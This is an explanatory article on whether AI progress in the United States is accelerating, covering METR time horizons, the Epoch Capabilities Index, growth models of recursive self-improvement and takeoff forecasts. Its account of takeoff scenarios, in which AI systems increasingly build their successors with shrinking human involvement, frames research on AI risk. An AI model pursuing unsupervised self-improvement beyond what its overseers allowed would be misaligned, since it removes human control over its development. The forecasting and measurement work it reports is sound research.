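# Whether AI progress is accelerating in the United States: the indicators of a takeoff and how to read them

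## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

AI progress accelerates when the best models start improving faster than before. They have improved quickly for years. The newer claim is that the pace has risen, partly because the companies that build these models now use them for much of the coding and experimenting that goes into their successors. Most of the argument concerns Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

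In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau, while Silicon Valley was debating whether progress was exponential or even faster. By June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated flatly that the rate of improvement was rising. In November, METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. These claims are easy to misread without a few distinctions.

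### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of AI is how capable the best models are on a given date. The rate is how much the level rises in a month or a year. Acceleration is a rise in the rate. A new model that beats every older one shows only that the level has risen. A field can move extremely fast for a decade without accelerating.

Whether the rate of AI progress has risen depends on the scale used to measure it. The clearest case is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, in working time for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's working time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than the expert.

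Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. Over four successive seven-month periods it gains one hour, then two, then four, then eight. Plotted in hours, this growth curves upward and may be called acceleration, but it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Researchers nearly always use the logarithmic scale, partly for convenience and partly because steady exponential growth fits the data well. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that it fitted much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. Under this convention, a constant doubling time counts as a constant rate of progress, even though the horizon gains more hours in each period.

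If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon multiplies by 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives about 3.3-fold growth a year, and 3.6 months gives about 10-fold. Moving from the slower rate to the faster one is a true acceleration, and roughly that has happened. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) reported that the horizon doubled around every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but every 109 days, or 3.6 months, for models released since 2024. The change is easy to overstate because the yearly multiple triples, from 3.3 to 10. The growth rate, which is the slope on the logarithmic chart, rises only by the ratio of the doubling times, 7 to 3.6, so it has slightly less than doubled. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised and enlarged its task set, the doubling time since 2024 fell further, to 89 days, which would mean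 about 17-fold growth a year.

Other measures of capability have no natural unit like the hour. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) merged the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one capability score per model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The score's units are arbitrary, because the statistical model fits the test results just as well if you multiply every score by ten or add fifty to each. The paper's estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year therefore means little by itself. The ratio of two slopes stays the same when the scores are rescaled this way, so "twice as steep" keeps its meaning, but the ratio would change if someone stretched the scale unevenly, such as more at the top than at the bottom.

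The index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well. By the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to task lengths that grow about 7.6-fold a year. The same progress is therefore linear on the index and exponential in hours. Someone who thinks the value of AI grows with the hours of work it can take on will see exponential growth where the index shows a steady rise. No scale has a strong claim to be the true one, so saying that progress has doubled is incomplete without specifying the scale.

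### Four shapes on a chart

Once the scale is fixed, a chart of the best models' scores over time can take four basic shapes. In a steady trend, the slope stays the same. In a step, the level jumps and then the old slope resumes. In a trend break, the slope changes on some date to a new constant value. In the fourth shape, the slope keeps rising. The table gives made-up scores for an index that gains 10 points in its first year under each shape.

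| Shape | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 | End of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Step of 10 points in year 2 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Trend break: slope doubles after year 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Rising slope: yearly gain doubles each year | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 |

At the end of year 2, the step, the trend break and the rising slope all give the same score. Only scores from later models can show which one is happening, and because real scores scatter around any line, it can take months to tell.

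The shapes have different causes. An unusually large training run can produce a step. Todd suggested that this might explain Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026 that scored well above the company's earlier trend. Todd's reasoning is that a company that uses much more computing power on one model gets future gains early, but cannot keep increasing the amount at that pace. A trend break is consistent with a new method that keeps producing gains. The usual example is reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before they answer.

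In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description combined a step with a trend break, using one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for the reasoning models. Several curves with a continuously rising slope did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact form of the growth remained uncertain.

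The doubled rate at Anthropic is ambiguous in the same way. Luisa Rodriguez, of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord interprets it as a one-off jump due to Mythos, with the underlying slope rising to only about 1.4 times its earlier value.

Only a slope that keeps rising indicates a takeoff. If a single trend break doubles the rate of progress, every advance that would have taken four years takes two. That would matter a great deal, but progress would not keep accelerating. When the slope keeps rising, each advance of the same size takes less time than the one before. In its first months, a takeoff would look like a trend break, so a break on the chart neither establishes a takeoff nor rules one out.

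### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, usually because AI does much of the work of improving AI. Some writers expect it to be very abrupt. *The Economist* describes a "fast take-off" in which AI systems work tirelessly as researchers and soon produce a system far beyond human intelligence (quoted in *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!). A takeoff could also stretch over years.

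The process behind this acceleration is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet. More broadly, RSI covers any case in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. "Full" RSI is the version without human involvement. The broad sense is more useful for reading evidence, because AI's help can grow for a long time while humans are still involved.

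Anthropic describes how that help has grown within the company. Until 2023, people wrote all the code. Then they began pasting in short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents (models that can act on a computer) wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. People still decided which problems mattered and which results to trust.

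In the suspected loop, a company trains a model and gives it to its own researchers. They delegate programming, debugging and running experiments to it, so they test more ideas each month. Some of these ideas lead to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same capability from less computing power. The next model is then ready sooner or is more capable, and it does a larger share of the work on the model after it.

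This loop may not make progress accelerate, because several things work against it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on research labour, so AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new, faster rate. Anthropic describes another constraint, known as Amdahl's law, in which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up come to limit the whole. When its staff began to produce far more code with AI, human review became the bottleneck.

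AI can speed up AI research a good deal even if the chart shows only a single trend break followed by a straight line. Cotra still treats compounding as the reasonable default, arguing that better models will keep speeding up the people who build them. The disagreement is over whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of making further progress.

### The kinds of evidence

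The loop runs mostly out of public view, and the available indicators each catch a part of it. Some measure outputs, meaning what the models can do:

- Benchmark indices such as the ECI combine many tests into one score per model.
- Task-length measurements track how long a job a model can complete, in human working time.
- Cyber results, such as newly found security flaws, show what models achieve on real targets outside a test (new mathematical proofs do the same in another field).

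The others look at how the models come about and when they appear:

- Process indicators record how AI companies use AI in research, and how much faster it makes their staff.
- Input indicators count the computing power, money and people that go into new models.
- Release dates show how often new models come out.

Outputs help show whether progress has sped up, but not why. Process indicators provide evidence about the cause. Inputs are the main alternative explanation, since a company that suddenly spends far more on training may improve faster with no feedback from AI. Release dates are the easiest indicator to collect and the weakest, because a company can split the same progress across more releases. In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI guarded against this by drawing a line between successive record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster improvement.

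Each kind of evidence is most useful as a check on the others. When Todd looked at Mythos, the benchmark scores alone were consistent with AI having made Anthropic's researchers fast enough to start the loop. He then turned to process evidence. Staff surveys suggested that AI multiplied researchers' output by four, but he leaned towards an outside estimate of about 1.6, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That was too little to explain the jump, so he thought a fluke or a large training run was more likely. METR, which had far better access in its later inspection, reached a different conclusion, but Todd was right to check one kind of indicator against another.

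### Why three companies matter more than the national average

Whether AI progress is accelerating in the United States depends largely on what happens inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), a skilled research staff and a large supply of computing power in the same place, and few organisations have all of these. The companies treat acceleration as a danger sign, and all three have set a threshold for it in their safety policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Anthropic's requires both a rate of progress double what the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and a plausible case that automation is a substantial cause.

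Combining the companies' models in one trend can also create a false pattern. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress. The lead can therefore pass between companies, so a line through the best models can follow one company and then another. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that this has already happened. In nostalgebraist's view, OpenAI's slope roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025, but anyone who combines the two changes may mistakenly conclude that the frontier has sped up twice and now moves four times as fast as before. The data for each company are sparse, but this possibility is reason enough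 to plot the companies separately.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks this explanation fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

National averages show almost none of this. Faster, Please! reported in June 2026 that American growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, had not clearly accelerated, even as Anthropic released a model that outscored every other public one. Most of the economy uses AI at some distance from the frontier, and gains shrink on the way to a finished product. The newsletter cites a study of more than 100,000 software developers in which AI coding tools raised the number of individual code changes by 180%, but the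 number of software releases by only 30%. American productivity could also surge without any progress at the frontier. Anthropic expects major changes in the economy even if models never improve again, because businesses have so far to go in adopting the ones they have.

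## What models of a takeoff predict

Most forecasts of a takeoff use some version of an equation that economists developed long before AI could do any research. The equation relates the rate of progress to research effort and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The growth model

Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability a company gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. In the standard model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, software grows at a proportional rate of

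*R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

times a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI companies have already stripped duplicated text out of their training data and worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of data, and nobody can make those gains twice. If *R* stays fixed while *S* rises, growth slows down.

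Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then supplies more research labour, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes *S*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, but if λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the work. Researchers usually express this as the ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of cumulative research effort produces roughly *r* doublings of software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same equation and finds the same threshold, with hyperbolic growth above *r* = 1.

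This example assumes β = 1 and that software first doubles in six months. With *r* = 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling, so the next two doublings take about 5.2 and 4.5 months. With *r* = 0.7, they take about 7.4 and 9.1 months. The table shows how many doublings have happened by the end of each year.

| Time since full automation | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
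| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 years | 4.2 | 6.0 | 10.8 |

After a year, the loop that fizzles and the loop that explodes are a third of a doubling apart, or two months of progress at the starting pace. No existing measure of AI capability could reliably detect a gap that small. After three years, the exploding loop is about a hundred times ahead. Mathematically, it reaches infinity after 46 months. Real software can't do that, so more detailed models limit how efficient software can get.

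The example also starts from full automation, which no company has reached. Until then, AI takes over a growing share of the research, which speeds up progress whatever the value of *r*. A company's rate of progress could double or triple during this transition and then fall again because *r* was below 1. An acceleration today is therefore weak evidence about what happens after the transition.

### Estimates of *r*

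Researchers estimate *r* from periods when people did the research and both research effort and software efficiency grew steadily. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. If effort doubled once a year while software efficiency doubled 1.2 times a year, *r* would be 1.2.

The highest recent estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. In the worked example above, the same tenfold rise takes about three and a half years at *r* = 1.2, because the timing also depends on β and the starting pace.

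*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower figure of 1.07 for the closest equivalent of *r*, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That interval ranges from a loop that dies out quickly to one that explodes.

The main difficulty is measuring how fast software efficiency improves. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. The published papers are also not fully independent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) builds on an earlier paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and both draw heavily on one set of estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. All of these estimates come from a period when people did the research, and *r* may change as software improves a thousandfold. The estimates slightly favor an *r* above 1, which makes an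 explosion a serious possibility, but they are too uncertain to support a forecast of one.

### What could hold the loop back

The simple model leaves out the chips that experiments need, and a software explosion, by definition, happens without a matching rise in computing power.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate this with two models and gets opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour and computing power substitute for each other well, so adding many AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The alternative model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Labour and computing power are then close to perfect complements, like drivers and trucks, and extra researchers achieve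 almost nothing without extra chips.

The question is therefore whether researchers can learn from small experiments what works in large models, which Chan and colleagues think is still open. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and AI might find better ways to extrapolate, but the benefits of some methods may only appear at full scale.

The second limit is research that AI cannot do. In the simple model, enough copies of a weak researcher equal one strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks, all of which must be done, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it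 does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

If AI can do half of research tasks, total research output can rise only about sixfold under Tadepalli's assumptions, even with unlimited computing power, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Learning new tasks raises this limit but doesn't add any labour, because unless AI also becomes more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

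Tadepalli estimated the speed of capability progress from METR's time horizons and found returns of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency was lower, at 1.07, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. An explosion happened in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs. It never happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out limits on the computing power available for experiments and training, and including them would lower the 49% figure.

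Training time and data are two smaller obstacles that could also matter. A large training run can take three months or more, and better methods do little until a model has been trained with them. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. This is partly true of AI research too, but checking results in biology often means waiting for laboratory experiments.

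### Davidson, the AI Futures Project and Erdil

Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion is plausible once AI can do all of AI research. Their argument does not address when AI will reach that point. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. He thought the estimate clearly meant that full automation was closer, but he changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating.

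Davidson found the first link in the loop stronger than he had thought, because better models had added much more research labour at Anthropic than he expected. He was less sure how much the extra labour speeds up research as a whole. Progress had doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that more labour hardly helps. It does not test the view he finds more plausible, that more labour helps until scarce computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. The last link, from research effort to better models, looked slightly stronger than before. He concluded that an explosion "could still go either way".

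The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further and gives dates. Its model tracks effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better software) and simulates how the pace of progress changes as AI does more of the research. The first version, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected less speed-up before full automation.

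Their dates then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder here is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a new way to set this date, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that AI's contribution, the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes slightly more than four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date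 of spring 2028. The full model also includes the feedback from automation and the time needed to train a model with new methods. Including the training time made very fast takeoffs less likely.

METR's report changed the forecast within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

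Several methods give similar dates. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty, and other simple methods give late 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November moved the median to February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May moved it later.

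These forecasts deserve attention, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Filtering the simulations corrects for that miss but does not explain it, and the authors could not settle on an explanation. The new dates depend mainly on METR's estimate for one company, and METR gives that estimate a wide range.

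Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower path. In a November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he said they disagreed mainly about the software-only loop. The loop would have to sustain improvement over many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data before it ran out. Erdil sees too little evidence for that and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

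Erdil still expects rapid progress, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough to need a plan. Erdil also expects artificial general intelligence much sooner than he did in an earlier interview with Patel, when he and Tamay Besiroglu thought it was about three decades away. His doubt fits the evidence well, because the estimates of *r* come from a much narrower range of improvement than an explosion would cover, and the best attempt to measure the compute bottleneck produced two different answers.

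### Older tests based on the economy

Before AI companies published figures on their own research, people looked for a takeoff in economic growth. In 2018, Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling needs about 19% growth a year, while world output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double.

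Anyone can check whether the definition is met, but it measures the economy rather than AI. If AI became superhuman in a year but businesses took a decade to adopt it, the takeoff could still count as slow under Christiano's criterion.

In a paper first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a point after which computing makes growth accelerate sharply. His answer depended on how easily information and computing can replace ordinary labour and materials. If they can do so easily enough, productivity growth should accelerate, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital rather than to workers. Nordhaus checked economic data for these and several other signs, found most of them absent, and concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests would detect a takeoff only after it had spread from a few companies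 to the wider economy.

### What to look for in benchmarks, prices and output

The positions differ most clearly on benchmark slopes. The AI Futures Project treats the ECI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every doubling adds the same number of points. In August 2026 it put the current pace at 15 points a year. It forecasts that the index will gain more than that over the next year and still more the year after. On the bottleneck view that Davidson finds plausible, the slope would climb to several times its old value and then level off. If Erdil is right, the slope should continue to depend on growth in computing power and data, with occasional steps and trend breaks but no sustained rise.

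Compute prices give a less direct signal. Todd argues that the price of computing power should move towards the value of the work AI can do with it. In spring 2026, renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost around $2 an hour, and Todd estimated that one chip could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each worker could replace an office employee paid $50 an hour, the chip would be worth far more than its rent. Chips normally get cheaper, so prices that rise year after year would fit a takeoff.

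Rising chip prices would fit a compute bottleneck as well as they fit an explosion. If AI makes research labour abundant but experiments still need chips, companies will bid up chip prices, and progress will be slower than in an explosion. Erdil's slower path could also raise prices for a time, if demand for useful AI grows faster than the supply of chips. A sustained rise would show that AI labour had become valuable, but it would be only weak evidence about *r*.

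Economic output should respond last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a burst of new technology would lead to an industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained rise in the rate at which industry expands. But the paper gives cognitive labour a weight of only about 0.7 in research effort, with physical labour and equipment making up the rest. By that formula, ten times as much cognitive labour produces only about five times as much research effort if physical labour and equipment stay the same. Factories, supply chains and regulation add further delays. In a survey cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the median AI researcher gave only a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI reaching roughly human level.

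The AI Futures Project's dates allow for AI research to be fully automated while output is still growing at its usual rate. Erdil's median for full automation leaves the economy until 2040 to change, so ordinary growth in 2027 would be compatible with either forecast.

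## Benchmark indices

A benchmark index can track progress for longer than any single test stays useful. On the best known index, the ECI from the research group Epoch AI, the top score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and kept that pace up to the summer of 2026.

### Why single tests wear out

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, is a typical example of saturation, which happens when scores get so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer measure progress. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, when random guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. The gains after GPT-4 are small because the exam left little room for improvement, so they don't show that AI progress almost stopped. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which limits legitimate scores to around 93%, and AI companies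 no longer report their MMLU results.

Hard tests have the opposite problem, because early models all score close to zero and look equally bad. Scores on any one benchmark therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve, flat, then steep, then flat again, even if the models improve at a constant rate. The lower half of that curve, viewed alone, looks like an acceleration.

### How an index joins them

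The ECI uses item response theory, a branch of statistics developed to compare people who have taken different exams. Its central formula is

probability of success = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

θ is the ability of the model and *b* is the difficulty of the test. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the score rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the ECI, *a* and *b* describe a whole benchmark, and the probability stands for the share of the benchmark that a model gets right.

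Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, and three models. Only model B has taken both tests.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

In this example, both benchmarks have *a* = 1, and the easy one has *b* = 0. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88%, and σ(2) is 0.88, so its ability is 2. B scores 12% on the hard benchmark, and σ(−2) is 0.12, so 2 − *b* = −2 and that benchmark's difficulty, *b*, is 4. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 4. A and C never took the same test, but their abilities are now on the same scale, with B halfway between them. The formula also predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark. That is only ten points above B, even though C is as far above B in ability as B is above A, because scores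 on the easy benchmark are close to saturation.

The example can be solved only because *a* was given. If the hard benchmark had *a* = 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 3 and C's ability at 3, which would halve C's lead over B. Finding the right value of *a* requires more models that took both tests. A model of ability 1 would score about 5% on the hard benchmark with the original *a* and 2% with *a* = 2, a gap that is hard to distinguish from chance on a test of a hundred questions. The estimates become much firmer with many models and benchmarks, but some of this uncertainty remains at the top of the scale, where few tests are hard enough and few models have taken them.

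Epoch AI sets the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in all subjects. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else gets a middling score, and the index doesn't show why.

### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

Epoch AI designed its April 2026 study to find out whether a straight line still described progress since 2023. It used four measures:

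- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of mathematical ability, built from results on individual questions in several collections of competition and harder problems
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model has to write working machine-learning code and gets a score for how accurately that code classifies data.

For the last two, Epoch applied the formula above to individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. With WeirdML, it first corrected for lucky guesses and for questions where a perfect score is impossible.

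Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, *y* is the score and *t* is time.

| Curve | Form | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new constant rate |
| Piecewise line | One break at most, placed by the data | A constant rate that may change once |
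| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | A rate that keeps multiplying |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite at a finite date |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so a close fit is weak evidence that it is right. Epoch instead used an expanding-window test, which measures how well each curve predicts later results. It fitted each curve to a short early stretch of data, usually at least four or five results, and measured how far the curve missed the results that came later. Then it added the next result to the early stretch and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch looked at several forecasting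 distances but decided in advance that six months would be the main one. That is far enough ahead to count as a forecast and still leaves enough data to check it.

The reasoning split, which has a jump and a slope two to three times steeper, did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. This result held for four ways of preparing the data. Epoch also removed results one at a time or in blocks to see whether the ranking of the curves would change. Several accelerating curves still did nearly as well on individual measures.

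The test somewhat favors the winning curve because Epoch chose the reasoning split in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought of it. This weakens the case for that curve more than the case for an acceleration, since other curves that bend upwards also beat the straight line.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change in the trend.

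### The ECI since 2024

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a single break in the ECI and found one in April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 after it. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The latest version from Epoch AI uses data from 1 September 2026 and separates the two kinds of model. Reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year, and non-reasoning models advanced by 6. These are some of the models that set a record for their kind when they came out:

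| Model | Release | Kind | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Non-reasoning | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Reasoning | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

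The newer figures make the break look larger, at 2.3 times rather than slightly less than double, mostly because the slower slope has dropped from 8 to 6. That slope depends heavily on where the line begins. The earlier analysis started in December 2021, although Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The new line starts with GPT-4, which scored about three points above it, and a high first point makes a rising line flatter. The acceleration is real in both versions, but the data are only precise enough to say that the rate "roughly doubled".

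The table also gives reason to doubt that reasoning models caused the whole change. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points in a year, about midway between the old pace and the new one, though the intervals allow anything from about 6 to 17. Still, April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and Epoch says the split is not clean. In the same period, companies also began to let models do more computation per answer and relied more on reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that has a model try tasks and strengthens whatever earned a good score.

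A takeoff would require the slope to have kept rising since then, and these figures show no sign of that. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Uncertainty in the scores at either end could hide a change of a few points a year, but probably not another doubling. No model had beaten Fable 5's 9 June record by 1 September, but that gap is unremarkable, since o1's record from December 2024 lasted longer.

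Epoch's projection gives a rough test for the next models. If the trend continues, a model that sets a new record in early December 2026 should score between about 165 and 175. That range is so wide that if the slope had doubled when Fable 5 came out, the trend itself would only just have passed the top of it by then. The data also predate GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, and the index leaves out unreleased models that companies use internally.

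### What the acceleration measures

The 2024 break came too early to be good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, since coding agents arrived only in 2025, even at Anthropic. The more likely causes are the new training methods and the extra computation per answer. These can raise the rate of progress without AI's help for as long as companies keep finding cheap ways to expand them.

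The gains may also cover fewer skills than the name "capabilities index" implies. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in the same way for legal judgement, management or taste in choosing research problems. Epoch says it would like to include benchmarks from other fields, but few cover a long enough range of models.

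Progress on WeirdML did not speed up with the others, although it is also a coding benchmark with automatic marking, so verifiability alone does not seem to explain the acceleration. The acceleration may be limited to coding under the conditions that companies train for, with tools and many attempts, but this is only a suspicion because it rests on a single exception and little early data. Even a narrow acceleration could matter for a takeoff, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with tools.

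Another objection is that the ECI is linear because its formula defines it that way. Epoch AI says a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A fixed gain in θ multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, and the method defines such gains as equal. In the worked example, a gain of two units of ability multiplies the odds by about 7.4, whether the model moves from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 4.

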